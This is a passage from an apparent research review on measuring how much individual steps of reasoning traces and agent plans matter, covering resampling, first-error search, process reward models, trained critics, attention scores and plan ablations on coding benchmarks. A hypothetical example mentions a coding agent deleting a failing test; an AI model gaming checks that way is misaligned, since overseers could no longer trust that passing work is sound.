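In a trace of 144 sentences, a researcher could sample before the first sentence and after every twelfth, which takes 13 batches. If only one stretch shows a change, repeatedly halving that stretch finds the sentence where the change occurs with at most four more batches. At 400 rollouts per batch, the 17 batches take 6,800 rollouts. This is less than half of the 14,500 that a full map takes at 100 per batch, and each comparison is twice as precise.

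Changes within a stretch can cancel out. In the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, the share of correct rollouts falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13. Someone who sampled only before sentence 6 and after sentence 13 would see the net change and might not look closer.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, a version of this search that Microsoft used to make training data for Phi-4. It keeps splitting an answer into smaller segments until each segment either changes the success rate by less than a threshold or is a single token. According to the report, the search finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves in nearly one direction throughout the answer. The report also says that every token the search finds is pivotal, but this would be true only with exact success rates, not with rates estimated from samples.

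Coarse sampling can also make a change appear later than it happened. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) measured when a model commits to an answer, using checkpoints at every tenth of the trace. When it added finer checkpoints on 50 mathematics problems, its measure of commitment was already about 90% after 2% of the trace, well before the first original checkpoint.

Another guide that takes little compute would be the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found this unreliable because a model may be uncertain between two tokens with nearly the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". It therefore uses rollouts to check whether the choice of token affects what follows.

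*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) combines a coarse pass with finer ones to find where an agent's run went wrong. It draws eight continuations from each of a set of points in a failed run, finds the region with the largest drop in success, and halves that region until it reaches two consecutive steps. It then increases the continuations at each of those two points to 32. A further stage looks for the point of no return, the earliest step after which it can certify that the success rate is at most 15%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 failures in a row are enough to certify this.

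The whole schedule uses 331 continuations per run on average, about as many as running 100 rollouts from each of three prefixes. The paper reports a standard error of about eight percentage points for the final drop. This is correct if the success rate after the step is close to zero, as one would expect in many failed runs, but the standard error would be 12.5 points if the success rates before and after the step were both near 50%.

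The schedule saves samples by keeping a point's first eight continuations when it raises the total to 32, but this biases the final estimate. Two batches of eight can easily differ by 25 percentage points by chance, and the search goes wherever the drop looks largest, so it favours points where the first eight continuations exaggerated the drop. A quarter of that error remains in the estimate based on all 32. Using only the 24 new continuations for the final estimate would remove the error but slightly increase the standard error.

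### Searching for the first error

A binary search can need even fewer samples when there is only one step to find. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use one in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* to find the first error in a wrong solution. Their system, OmegaPRM, draws eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If at least one reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts for testing every piece.

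This search works if some rollouts succeed from every prefix before a certain point and none succeed from any prefix after it. With only eight rollouts per prefix, a good prefix can be mistaken for a bad one. If its success rate is 10%, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time, and the search will then move to the wrong half and never come back. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, but they acknowledge that the remaining labels are noisy.

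*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) deals with a similar problem when dividing rollouts among training questions. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of rollouts before calculating the success rate. After eight failures and no successes, the estimate is 10% instead of zero, so the question can still receive more rollouts. A search along a trace could use the same estimate to decide when to run more rollouts from a prefix.

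Even with perfect measurements, the search finds the step after which the agent can't recover, which may not be the most influential step. For example, a coding agent's chance of success might fall from 90% to 15% at step 5, when it patches the wrong module, and from 15% to zero at step 20, when it deletes the failing test. Eight rollouts from just after step 5 would include at least one success 73% of the time, so the search would usually continue towards step 20, even though step 5 reduced the chance of success far more.

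The search for the first error can start somewhere other than the middle of the solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the position of the first error was strongly related to the problem's difficulty. It uses difficulty to choose where the search starts, which saves one round out of three in its example.

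Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labelled examples as testing every step with the same amount of computation. Halving can't account for most of that gain, since it reduces the number of tests by a factor of four when there are 16 pieces. The rest presumably comes from storing all the rollouts and starting new searches from them, which gives many examples with a shared beginning.

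### Why rough labels are good enough for training

Those examples are for training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had already trained one without searching. They had a separate seven-billion-parameter model complete each solution eight times from every step. A step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any completion does. This score is the success rate after the step. It does not subtract the rate before the step, as an advantage would, although Du and colleagues describe the two as equivalent.

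The labels were useful despite being rough. Training Mistral-7B with rewards for each step raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, which is 2.3 points higher than the 81.8% it reached with rewards for the final answer alone. OmegaPRM's labels added a similar 2.2 points on MATH500, where a Gemini Pro model reached 67.2% with a majority vote among 64 answers and 69.4% when step scores were added. Luo and colleagues' headline gain is larger because it compares 69.4% with the model's original 51%.

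Training tolerates noisy labels because the reward model learns from so many of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, labelled about 440,000 solutions. If the labels for similar steps are too high about as often as they are too low, the model learns roughly the average. For the same reason, it can be better to draw a few samples at many steps than many samples at a few steps. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trained software agents with a fixed number of extra rollouts per attempt, and spreading them over more decision points worked at least as well as drawing more at fewer points. Doubling the rollouts at each point raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 21%, compared with the 41% expected if those rollouts were the only source of noise. The paper ran this comparison with only one training seed, so small differences between the settings may be due to chance.

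During training, researchers can also reuse rollouts they have already generated. *CDPR* (2026), a method for training models to make medical diagnoses, stores the rollouts from ordinary training. To score a decision, it uses stored rollouts if enough of them match, and otherwise samples new ones. Some of the stored rollouts come from earlier versions of the model, so they may not show what the current version would do.

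Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the upward bias in hard labels. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so any prefix with a success rate above zero will get a 1 given enough completions. A prefix with a 5% success rate gets a 1 about a third of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their hard labels agreed with human judgments 86% of the time with four completions and less often with more. They saw little difference between hard and soft labels in the final results, but Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave higher accuracy at classifying steps, 70.1% compared with 63.3% for hard labels.

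The separate model is another source of consistent error, but its importance depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave better labels, which makes sense if the goal is to tell whether a step is correct. But a stronger model is a worse choice for measuring how a step affected the model that wrote it, because the stronger model may recover where the original would fail.

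The other 440,000 solutions do not make the estimate for one step in one trace more precise. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the standard error of the advantage is up to 25 percentage points, and the smallest change a researcher could reliably detect is about 70 points. If three of eight rollouts succeed before a step and five of eight succeed after it, the measured advantage is 25 points, but a step with no effect would often produce a difference that large.

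## Can importance be predicted without resampling?

Current evidence suggests that importance can be predicted only roughly without resampling. Trained models that read a trace can find some of the important steps when the trace ends in a wrong answer, but few of them when it ends in a correct one. Scores computed from a model's attention take very little compute, but they agree only weakly with resampling results.

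### Asking a model to read the trace

Du and colleagues located load-bearing steps by pooling rollouts, then tested whether other models could pick out the same steps. Most of their tests used traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off, in which about 2% of steps are load-bearing.

The geometry trace described earlier shows why importance is hard to predict without resampling. Two of its self-checks look similar, but only the one about point A, at step 305, raised the probability of the final answer, from about 52% to about 94%. A model that judged this trace did not precisely identify the steps that mattered most to the answer.

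The readers in the main tests were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They had no extra training when used as judges. Each judge was given the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. The prompt included a warning that most steps change little.

Du and colleagues also trained the same four models as critics on measured success rates from 80% of the data in five sets of mathematics problems. At each prefix, a critic predicts the probability of the trace's own final answer, and the difference between neighbouring predictions is its estimate of the advantage. The researchers tested the critics on the remaining 20% and on a sixth set, AMC 23, not used in training.

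### Precision, recall and the noise ceiling

Du and colleagues rank the steps by predicted importance and measure the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy would be a useless score here because a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time.

Suppose a judge ranks 1,000 steps by importance, of which 20 are load-bearing, and we read down its list. Precision is the share of the steps read so far that are load-bearing. Recall is the share of the 20 that we have found. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100%. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are load-bearing.

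No judge could be expected to score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues split each prefix's 50 rollouts in half, ranked the steps by the advantages measured in one half, and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. This gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

A reader can score above the ceiling. With 25 rollouts on each side, a measured advantage can have a standard error of 14 percentage points, so someone who knew the true probabilities would produce a better ranking than one computed from half the rollouts. In one test on traces from Qwen3-8B, the largest critics slightly exceeded the ceiling. A reader that scores well below 0.6 is therefore doing worse than a fairly noisy measurement.

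### How well the judges and critics did

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the held-out data, about a ninth of the ceiling, and 0.080 on AMC 23, about a sixth of the ceiling there. The smallest judge scored close to chance. Judges improved with size, so a frontier model might do better than these fairly small open ones.

The judges' performance also depended on how they were asked. All four performed at about chance level when they estimated the probability of the final answer at each prefix and Du and colleagues subtracted neighbouring estimates. One likely reason is that detecting a change of ten percentage points this way requires two separate estimates to be consistent to within a few points.

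Training helped the critics much more than size did. The next table shows their results on the held-out data. The last two columns give the precision among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest.

| Traces ending in | Critics, area under the curve | Ceiling | Critics, precision in top 0.5% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incorrect answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 | 0.55–0.60 | About 0.6 |
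| A correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |

On incorrect traces, the critics' most confident choices were about as reliable as a second set of rollouts, but they cover few of the steps that matter. If 20 of 1,000 steps are load-bearing and a reviewer inspects the critic's top five, about three will be load-bearing and the reviewer will miss the other 17. If the reviewer inspects the top 2%, precision drops to about half of the ceiling. On correct traces, fewer than one of the top five would be load-bearing.

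The critics did worse on thinking traces, where only about 0.5% of steps are load-bearing. They scored between 0.037 and 0.066 on the data closest to their training, against a ceiling of about 0.3. Predicting importance without resampling would save the most computation on these traces.

### Why incorrect traces seem easier

Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct answer. They also acknowledge a less interesting explanation, which is that the important step in an incorrect trace is often one that states an answer, and such steps are easy to recognise.

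Suppose a model can no longer reach the correct answer, 45, but could still give any of several wrong ones. It then writes a paragraph concluding that the answer is 42, which raises the probability of 42 from 30% to 100%. That paragraph has a self-advantage of 0.7. A critic can find it by looking for the first appearance of 42, without understanding how the reasoning went wrong. The critics and judges also saw the correct answer, so they could tell that 42 was wrong.

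The results for correctness-based advantage support this explanation. On correct traces, this measure is identical to self-advantage, so the same steps count as load-bearing. On incorrect traces, the paragraph about 42 no longer counts, because the probability of 45 was already zero. Relative to chance, the critics did at least as well on correct traces as on incorrect ones with this measure. It therefore seems that incorrect traces appeared easier largely because of steps that settle which wrong answer the model gives. The evidence is limited because only 0.3% to 1.2% of steps in incorrect traces are load-bearing by this measure.

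Two further tests would help settle the matter. One would leave out every step that announces a result, and the other would hide the correct answer from the critics. Someone reviewing an agent's work usually doesn't have the correct answer, so the published scores may overstate how well a critic would do in practice.

### What a reader can't see

A careful reader could see part of what made step 305 important by checking the coordinates of point A and finding the sign error. But the reader would also have to know how likely the model was to reach the same answer without that sentence. The 52% figure was calculated from continuations that aren't in the text. If the model would have found the error a few lines later in nearly every continuation, the same sentence would have had almost no advantage.

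This limits what we can infer from a reader's grades. A person or model may be good at checking whether each step is correct, since correctness depends on the problem and the text. Grading how much a step contributed also requires knowing how the model behaves. Someone who trains a model on such grades could reward steps that sound decisive but had no effect. A reviewer who reads only the steps that look important could be misled in a similar way.

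A forecaster can learn to predict a model's behaviour to some extent. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict from a single trace how often the original model would repeat its answer and how much removing a given part of the prompt would change it. The training labels came from running the original model ten times on each version of the prompt. Once trained, a forecaster needs only one pass over a trace. Its predictions were more accurate than those GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made from reading the same traces, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

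The forecaster started as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, and its predictions got worse when the researchers started it from random weights or removed the reasoning from its input. Du and colleagues found that critics of different sizes performed about equally well, which they take as a sign that the text may contain little usable information about importance. The forecaster results suggest another explanation. The smallest critic started from the model that wrote the traces, which may have compensated for its size. Even with that advantage, it did poorly on correct traces.

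Parts of a prompt are also easier to assess than steps of a trace, because the model can often regenerate a step that the researcher removes but usually can't work out a fact removed from a word problem. A forecaster for steps would have to learn which ones the model tends to recover, and it would have few examples of important steps to learn from.

### Attention heads that focus on a few sentences

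Researchers with access to a model's internals can look at its attention instead of its text. Attention is computed by many units called heads, each of which spreads a total weight of one over the current token and the earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues searched the 1,920 heads of the 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* for those that concentrate their weight on a few sentences.

They averaged each head's attention weights over the tokens in every pair of sentences, then calculated the average attention each sentence received from later ones, ignoring pairs fewer than four sentences apart. For each head, they computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so its tendency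 to focus on a few sentences is fairly stable.

A sentence's receiver-head score is the attention it receives from these heads. The score requires almost no extra computation, since the model calculates its attention weights anyway. Sentences with higher scores tended to have larger effects on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of 20 traces.

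That correlation concerns effects on later sentences rather than on the final answer, and the two can differ. For example, receiver heads attended heavily to self-checking sentences, but these sentences had fairly low counterfactual importance for the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its score in two opposing ways. Later sentences share a fixed amount of attention with more earlier text, which lowers their scores. But they are also closer to the sentences that follow them, and nearby text tends to receive more attention. Bogdan and colleagues found no evidence that position invalidated their results, although they did little to correct for it. Resampling scores may depend on position too, so some of the correlation could reflect position rather than importance.

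### Removing the heads

To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and had the model attempt 32 problems 16 times each. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of other heads in the same layers. With no heads disabled, the model's accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
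| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads is statistically significant, but by then the model has lost more than a quarter of its heads and performs badly in both cases. The experiment suggests that receiver heads contribute more to accuracy than other heads, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to determine the answer.

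A more direct test would disable the heads and then measure each sentence's importance again by resampling. In an informal follow-up on one problem with 12 rollouts, disabling receiver heads reportedly doubled the counterfactual importance of planning sentences, but disabling random heads also increased it. The sample is also too small for KL scores, because even with 12 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.08 nats on average.

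### Blocking attention to one sentence

The other internal method in *Thought Anchors*, mentioned earlier as a way to measure direct effects, blocks all attention to one sentence and records how the model's predictions for later tokens change. Its average rank correlation with resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 at short range.

In the base-16 problem, resampling gives the highest importance to sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Blocking attention instead reveals strong links from sentence 12, which first mentions a leading zero, to sentence 43, where the model restates the conflicting answer of 19, and to sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. These links help to show how the argument fits together, but not where the model became likely to succeed.

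The method has its own sources of error. Blocking a sentence leaves an unnatural gap in the model's context, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap takes the model outside its normal conditions. A change in the predicted tokens may also reflect wording more than meaning. The method doesn't account for the model recovering from the missing sentence, because the model never writes a different continuation.

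### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Suppose a trace has 144 sentences and we want to find the 14 or so that resampling would rank in the top tenth. If we choose the top tenth by another score that has a rank correlation of 0.22 with the resampling score, about 18% of our choices will be right, assuming both scores are roughly normally distributed. That is two or three sentences, compared with one or two if we chose at random. At a correlation of 0.34, about 24% would be right.

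Noise in the resampling scores lowers these correlations, so the true agreement must be stronger than they suggest. If half of the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.31, which would still leave about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. The correlations are evidence that the methods detect something related, but they are too low for one method to replace another for judging whether a particular step mattered.

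### Attribution methods for long traces

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the preceding text. They analyse existing text, which takes much less computation than generating more. Wei and colleagues' method, which deletes one unit at a time, needs about 150 passes over a trace of 144 sentences and a short question, whereas a full resampling map needs 14,500 rollouts.

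Wei and colleagues tested their rankings by deleting the highest-ranked units and measuring how far the probability of the later text fell. Their method beat the attention-blocking method in nearly every comparison across four models and five datasets. They also asked language models to rank the units by reading them. On GSM8K, the best of these rankings scored 43% to 71% as high as the rankings from their own method, depending on which model had written the trace.

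This is further evidence that reading a trace is a poor way to find what a model relies on. But the test favours the paper's method over the alternatives, because the test, like the method, deletes units and records the fall in probability. The test doesn't show whether the high-ranking steps would still have large effects if the model rewrote the rest of the trace.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with applying older attribution methods to long traces. On a retrieval task, an older method assigned most of the credit for the answer to the reasoning text, whose share rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The method then missed most of the relevant information in the prompt. The paper's method, FlashTrace, first traces the answer to the reasoning tokens and then traces those tokens back to the prompt, giving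 more weight to those that mattered more in the first stage.

FlashTrace also treats a whole stretch of output as a single target instead of analysing it token by token. For 5,000 tokens of output, this took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. On tasks that involve following a chain of variable assignments, the top tenth of its ranking contained 51% to 76% of the relevant prompt tokens. No other method in the comparison exceeded about 25%.

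These results concern parts of the prompt, not steps of the trace. The first stage does assign weights to the reasoning tokens, but a high weight may only mean that a token is close to the answer and repeats it. Pan and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how much information passes from one token to another, rather than a direct causal effect. They check it by altering the prompt and measuring the probability of the existing output, so their tests don't show whether it agrees with resampling. Their comparison with an "Exhaustive Token-Level Rollout" also involves no sampled continuations, despite its name.

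*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on the model's parameters and measures how much its confidence in the answer changes. This method assumes that, before writing a step, the model already encodes a prediction of that step and the reasoning after it. Resampling doesn't need this assumption because the model actually writes the continuations.

None of these calculations on a fixed text can measure whether the model would write a removed step again. Macar and colleagues need to know this to calculate resilience and counterfactual++ importance, so they sample new continuations.

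The public rollouts from Du and colleagues would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could rank the same steps by receiver-head score, by attribution and by a critic, and compare each ranking with the load-bearing labels and the noise ceiling.

A score that takes little compute can help decide where to sample first. In an incorrect trace of 200 steps, the top 0.5% of a critic's ranking is a single step, which a researcher can check with fresh rollouts. If that step doesn't matter, the rest of the ranking is little help in choosing where to look next, and coarse sampling becomes the better choice.

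## What can these measures show about a plan that an agent is given to carry out?

Resampling can show how much each step of a given plan changes an agent's chance of success, but the result depends on what happens to the rest of the plan when a step changes. Measuring each step's effect precisely also takes thousands of full runs.

When a model plans for itself, it generates each step from the text before it. When a planner, which may be a person or a model, writes a plan for an executor, the executor receives the whole plan with the task before starting work. The executor can read step 4 before it starts step 1, so a researcher can't test step 2 by continuing from the middle of the plan. The researcher has to change the plan and run the executor from the start.

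### Two ways to replace a step

Suppose a planner writes this plan for a coding agent:

1. Find the code that handles the reported input.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Patch the code.
4. Run the test from step 2 again.

To find out what step 2 contributes, a researcher can have the planner write something else in its place, such as "Read the recent changes to this code". The planner can then rewrite steps 3 and 4 to fit, so that step 4 becomes "Run the project's existing tests". Or the researcher can leave steps 3 and 4 as they were, in which case step 4 mentions a test that doesn't exist. These choices give two different effects:

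rewrite effect of step k = success rate when the planner keeps steps 1 to k and rewrites the rest − success rate when it keeps only steps 1 to k − 1 and rewrites the rest

swap effect of step k = success rate with the original plan − success rate when only step k changes

The rewrite effect is the step's advantage when the planner and executor are treated as one system. The planner rewrites the later steps on both sides of the comparison, because using the original plan's later steps on one side would credit step k with any luck in those steps.

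Suppose the agent fixes the bug in 80% of runs with the original plan, and in 80% when the planner keeps steps 1 and 2 and rewrites the rest. If the planner replaces step 2 and rewrites the later steps, the agent succeeds in 72% of runs. If the planner replaces only step 2, the agent succeeds in 55%, because some runs waste effort looking for the missing test. The rewrite effect is 8 percentage points and the swap effect is 25.

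The rewrite effect can also be larger than the swap effect. If step 4 were "Check that the patch passes a test that failed before", the agent would have to write a failing test anyway, so swapping step 2 might change very little. A planner that rewrites everything after step 2 might leave out testing, which would do more harm. Reviewers need the swap effect when they want to change one line of a plan and the rewrite effect when they are deciding whether to ask for a different approach.

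Writing a plan takes far fewer tokens than carrying it out, so the researcher can save tokens by discarding replacements that mean the same as the original before running the executor. Each run should use a newly written replacement, because reusing one would limit the result to that particular alternative.

Neither of these is a direct effect, because the executor's later actions can change. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why direct effects are hard to interpret for agents. It uses an artificial process in which a tool call copies a retrieved value 90% of the time. If the retrieved value changes, the agent would make the original tool call only 10% of the time, so a direct effect, which holds that call fixed, describes behaviour that the agent rarely shows. The swap effect has a milder version of this problem, since the planner might never have written the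 mismatched plan.

Both effects also depend on the executor. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that success alone can't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. With an executor matched to the type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on a set of simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair.

### Removing a phase from a coding agent's plan

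The largest experiment on plans given to agents used deletion, which is simpler than either kind of replacement. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search files and run commands, with four models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The standard plan was to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. In the seven other settings, the researchers removed the whole plan, removed "reproduce", removed "validate", added regression tests, added a closing summary, moved "patch" before "reproduce", or repeated the plan every five steps. Including a smaller set of harder tasks, the experiment had 21,120 runs, which corresponds to three runs per model on each task with the standard plan and one with each other version.

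They measured compliance partly by fidelity, which is the number of phases in the plan divided by the total of those phases and any extra ones the agent carried out. With three phases left in the plan, one extra phase gives 0.75 and two give 0.6. The ranges below cover both solved and unsolved tasks.

| Model | Fidelity without "reproduce" | Success without "reproduce" | Fidelity without "validate" | Success without "validate" |
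|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75–0.76 | Fell notably | 0.68–0.69 | Fell sharply |
| Devstral-small | 0.53–0.56 | Fell notably | 0.63–0.67 | Fell less than without "reproduce" |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.97–0.98 | Fell | 0.84–0.87 | Fell slightly |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95–0.98 | Fell substantially | 1.00 | Lowest of the four models |

Success can fall when a phase is removed even if that phase wasn't useful. Without "reproduce", DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 349 of the 497 tasks, which often ended the run. But it did the same in 413 tasks when Liu and colleagues only added a summary at the end. Its failures therefore seem to come at least partly from sensitivity to changes in the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) found a related problem when it deleted a model's reasoning, which removed the expected format along with the content. The model seemed to depend less on the content when the comparison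 used neutral filler text instead.

Deleting a phase from a plan can also act as an instruction to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that went straight from navigation to patching. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Deleting the reproduction phase to measure its importance therefore compares "reproduce the bug" with something close to "don't reproduce the bug", rather than with what the agent would have done on its own.

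Chance accounts for many of the differences on individual tasks. In three runs with the same standard plan, the outcome varied on 19% of tasks for GPT-5 mini and on 42% for DeepSeek-R1. Without a plan, the four models together fixed 96 bugs that they had not fixed with the standard plan, but only 31 of these had remained unfixed in all three runs with that plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then patch the code repeatedly to try to pass it.

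Even three failures in a row don't prove that a plan was at fault. An agent that fixes a bug 10% of the time will fail three times in a row 73% of the time. Among 100 such bugs, about seven would be fixed on the fourth attempt after three failures. If the agent got a new plan before that attempt, the plan would seem to have made those bugs solvable, even if it had no effect.

### When the agent would have done it anyway

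Removing the entire plan only slightly reduced the performance of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they already tended to work in a similar way without it. Removing "validate" also had little effect on DeepSeek-V3's performance, but for the opposite reason, as it tended to skip validation when it had no plan. The log of actions can show whether an agent takes a step without being told to or ignores it, but not whether the agent would follow a different instruction.

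In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents tasks with two useful pieces of information, A and B, that they could look up in either order. They wrote two plans that differed only in one phrase, which put either A or B first. On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered that rate by only 6 percentage points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered it by almost 91.

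The effect of removing a plan can depend on an arbitrary detail of the task. In a separate experiment with 20 retail tasks, A was the first record in a customer's list and B was the last. Luna looked up A first in 96.7% of runs without a plan, so adding the A-first plan raised that share by only 3.3 points. When the researchers reversed the list, the share without a plan fell to zero, and the same plan raised it by 100 points. Switching priorities had an effect of 100 points with either list order.

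A large effect from changing an instruction doesn't show that the original instruction was helpful. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) had models write a short "preplan" before planning the solution to a mathematics problem, then replaced the preplan and let the models write the rest. With a preplan from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy, using a majority vote of 16 answers, fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. With a generic placeholder, it fell only to 94.2%. The model clearly uses the preplan's content, but accuracy was only about three points higher with the original preplan than with the placeholder.

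A researcher should test whether a plan controls an agent by replacing an instruction with an equally reasonable alternative, and whether the plan improves the result by comparing against what the planner or executor would otherwise have done.

### Using the next action as the outcome

Looking only at the agent's next action takes much less computation than finishing every run. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *AGORA*, used this approach to decide which past steps a compressed history should keep. They took 21,523 pairs, each consisting of a current situation and one past step, from 1,244 runs on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. For each pair, they asked the model for its next action eight times, four times with the full history and four times with the past step removed. They matched the answers into four pairs and calculated

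label = number of pairs in which the next actions differ / 4

In one example, an agent has picked up a metal block and needs to cool it. When the pick-up step is removed from its history, the agent looks at the block instead of placing it in a cold bath. Removing an earlier step, in which the agent looked at a thermometer, doesn't change the next action, so that step counts as unimportant.

Drawing several samples makes the label less erratic but doesn't remove its bias, although Zhang and Sun say it absorbs the randomness in the model's choices. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two actions, two samples will differ half the time even if the missing step has no effect, and the average label will be 0.5. Subtracting the rate at which samples with the same full history differ would correct this. Li and colleagues measured that kind of disagreement and found that two runs with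 identical plans had different results in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on the model and task.

A change in the next action also may not affect the task's outcome. An agent might open two files in a different order and write the same patch. Conversely, an order number noted early may have no effect on the next action but be needed ten actions later.

Zhang and Sun's results suggest that the labels are only modestly useful for preserving success. The average reward was 0.42 with the full history and 0.387 with their compressed version. A simpler version, which had no trained scorer and kept only the two most recent past steps, averaged 0.356. When they trained the scorer on noisier labels, from a single comparison instead of four, the average fell to 0.328, which is lower than with no scorer.

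Li and colleagues measured both the first lookup and task completion in the same runs. On 15 retail tasks, switching the plan's priority shifted Luna's choice of what to look up first by 93 points. Luna completed the task in 80.0% of runs without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. Each condition had 45 runs, so these differences amount to one or two runs. The plan strongly controlled the first lookup, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful or harmful effect on task completion.

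A plan's direct influence on the next action may also fade quickly. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, kept a model's actions and observations fixed and compared its internal activations with and without the plan in its context. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second. The plan may still influence later actions indirectly, through the first action and its result. Liu and colleagues also found that repeating the plan every five steps improved success, so its text can help later in a run.

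### Explaining a run that has already failed

After a failure, a reviewer may want to know which action caused it. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Jia, Huang and colleagues used judge models that read the log and check, among other things, whether the actions follow the plan. The judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked. But an error in the log isn't necessarily the reason for the failure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns that a judge shown the later actions and the result can't give a valid estimate of one action's effect.

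Rerunning the agent can also mislead if the researcher compares many new runs with the single original result. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that redrawing an irrelevant early action also redraws the decisive action after it, so the early action seems to matter. In Mahale's artificial process, half of the score comes from the retrieval and half from the tool call. If the original run scored 1, redrawing either the retrieval or the irrelevant action before it lowers the average score to 0.5.

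Comparing batches from just before and just after each step avoids this. Both batches average 0.5 for the useless step, so its advantage is zero. The retrieval raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95, so its advantage is 0.45. Mahale instead reuses the original run's random draws for the later steps. This also scores the useless step zero, but it scores the decisive retrieval zero in about one run in ten, because the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel in those runs.

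### What a map of a plan costs

Detecting a ten-point change in success takes about 392 runs per version of the plan in the worst case. To measure the swap effects of a six-step plan, a researcher needs one batch for the original plan and one for each changed step:

7 × 392 = 2,744 full runs

The rewrite effects also need seven batches, since neighbouring steps can share them. Measuring both kinds of effect takes 12 batches, or 4,704 runs, because both sets include the original plan and the version that changes only the last step. Correcting for testing six steps at once raises the number of runs for seven batches from 2,744 to about 4,200. These totals cover one plan and one bug. Even without the correction, the 21,120 runs in Liu and colleagues' study would produce fewer than eight maps.

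For swap effects, the original plan should get more runs than each changed version because it appears in all six comparisons. With about 676 runs for the original and 276 for each changed version, the same precision takes about 2,330 runs in total, 15% fewer than if the runs were split equally.

Measuring a step's average effect over many bugs can take fewer runs, because an agent almost always fixes some bugs and almost never fixes others, so results vary less by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by their power analysis, detecting a two-point gain over the 500 tasks takes about nine runs per task, or 4,500 runs in total. Detecting a ten-point gain would take a twenty-fifth as many, or about 180 runs per version, if the step has a similar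 effect on every task. Seven versions would then take about 1,260 runs, but the result wouldn't show which step mattered for a particular bug.

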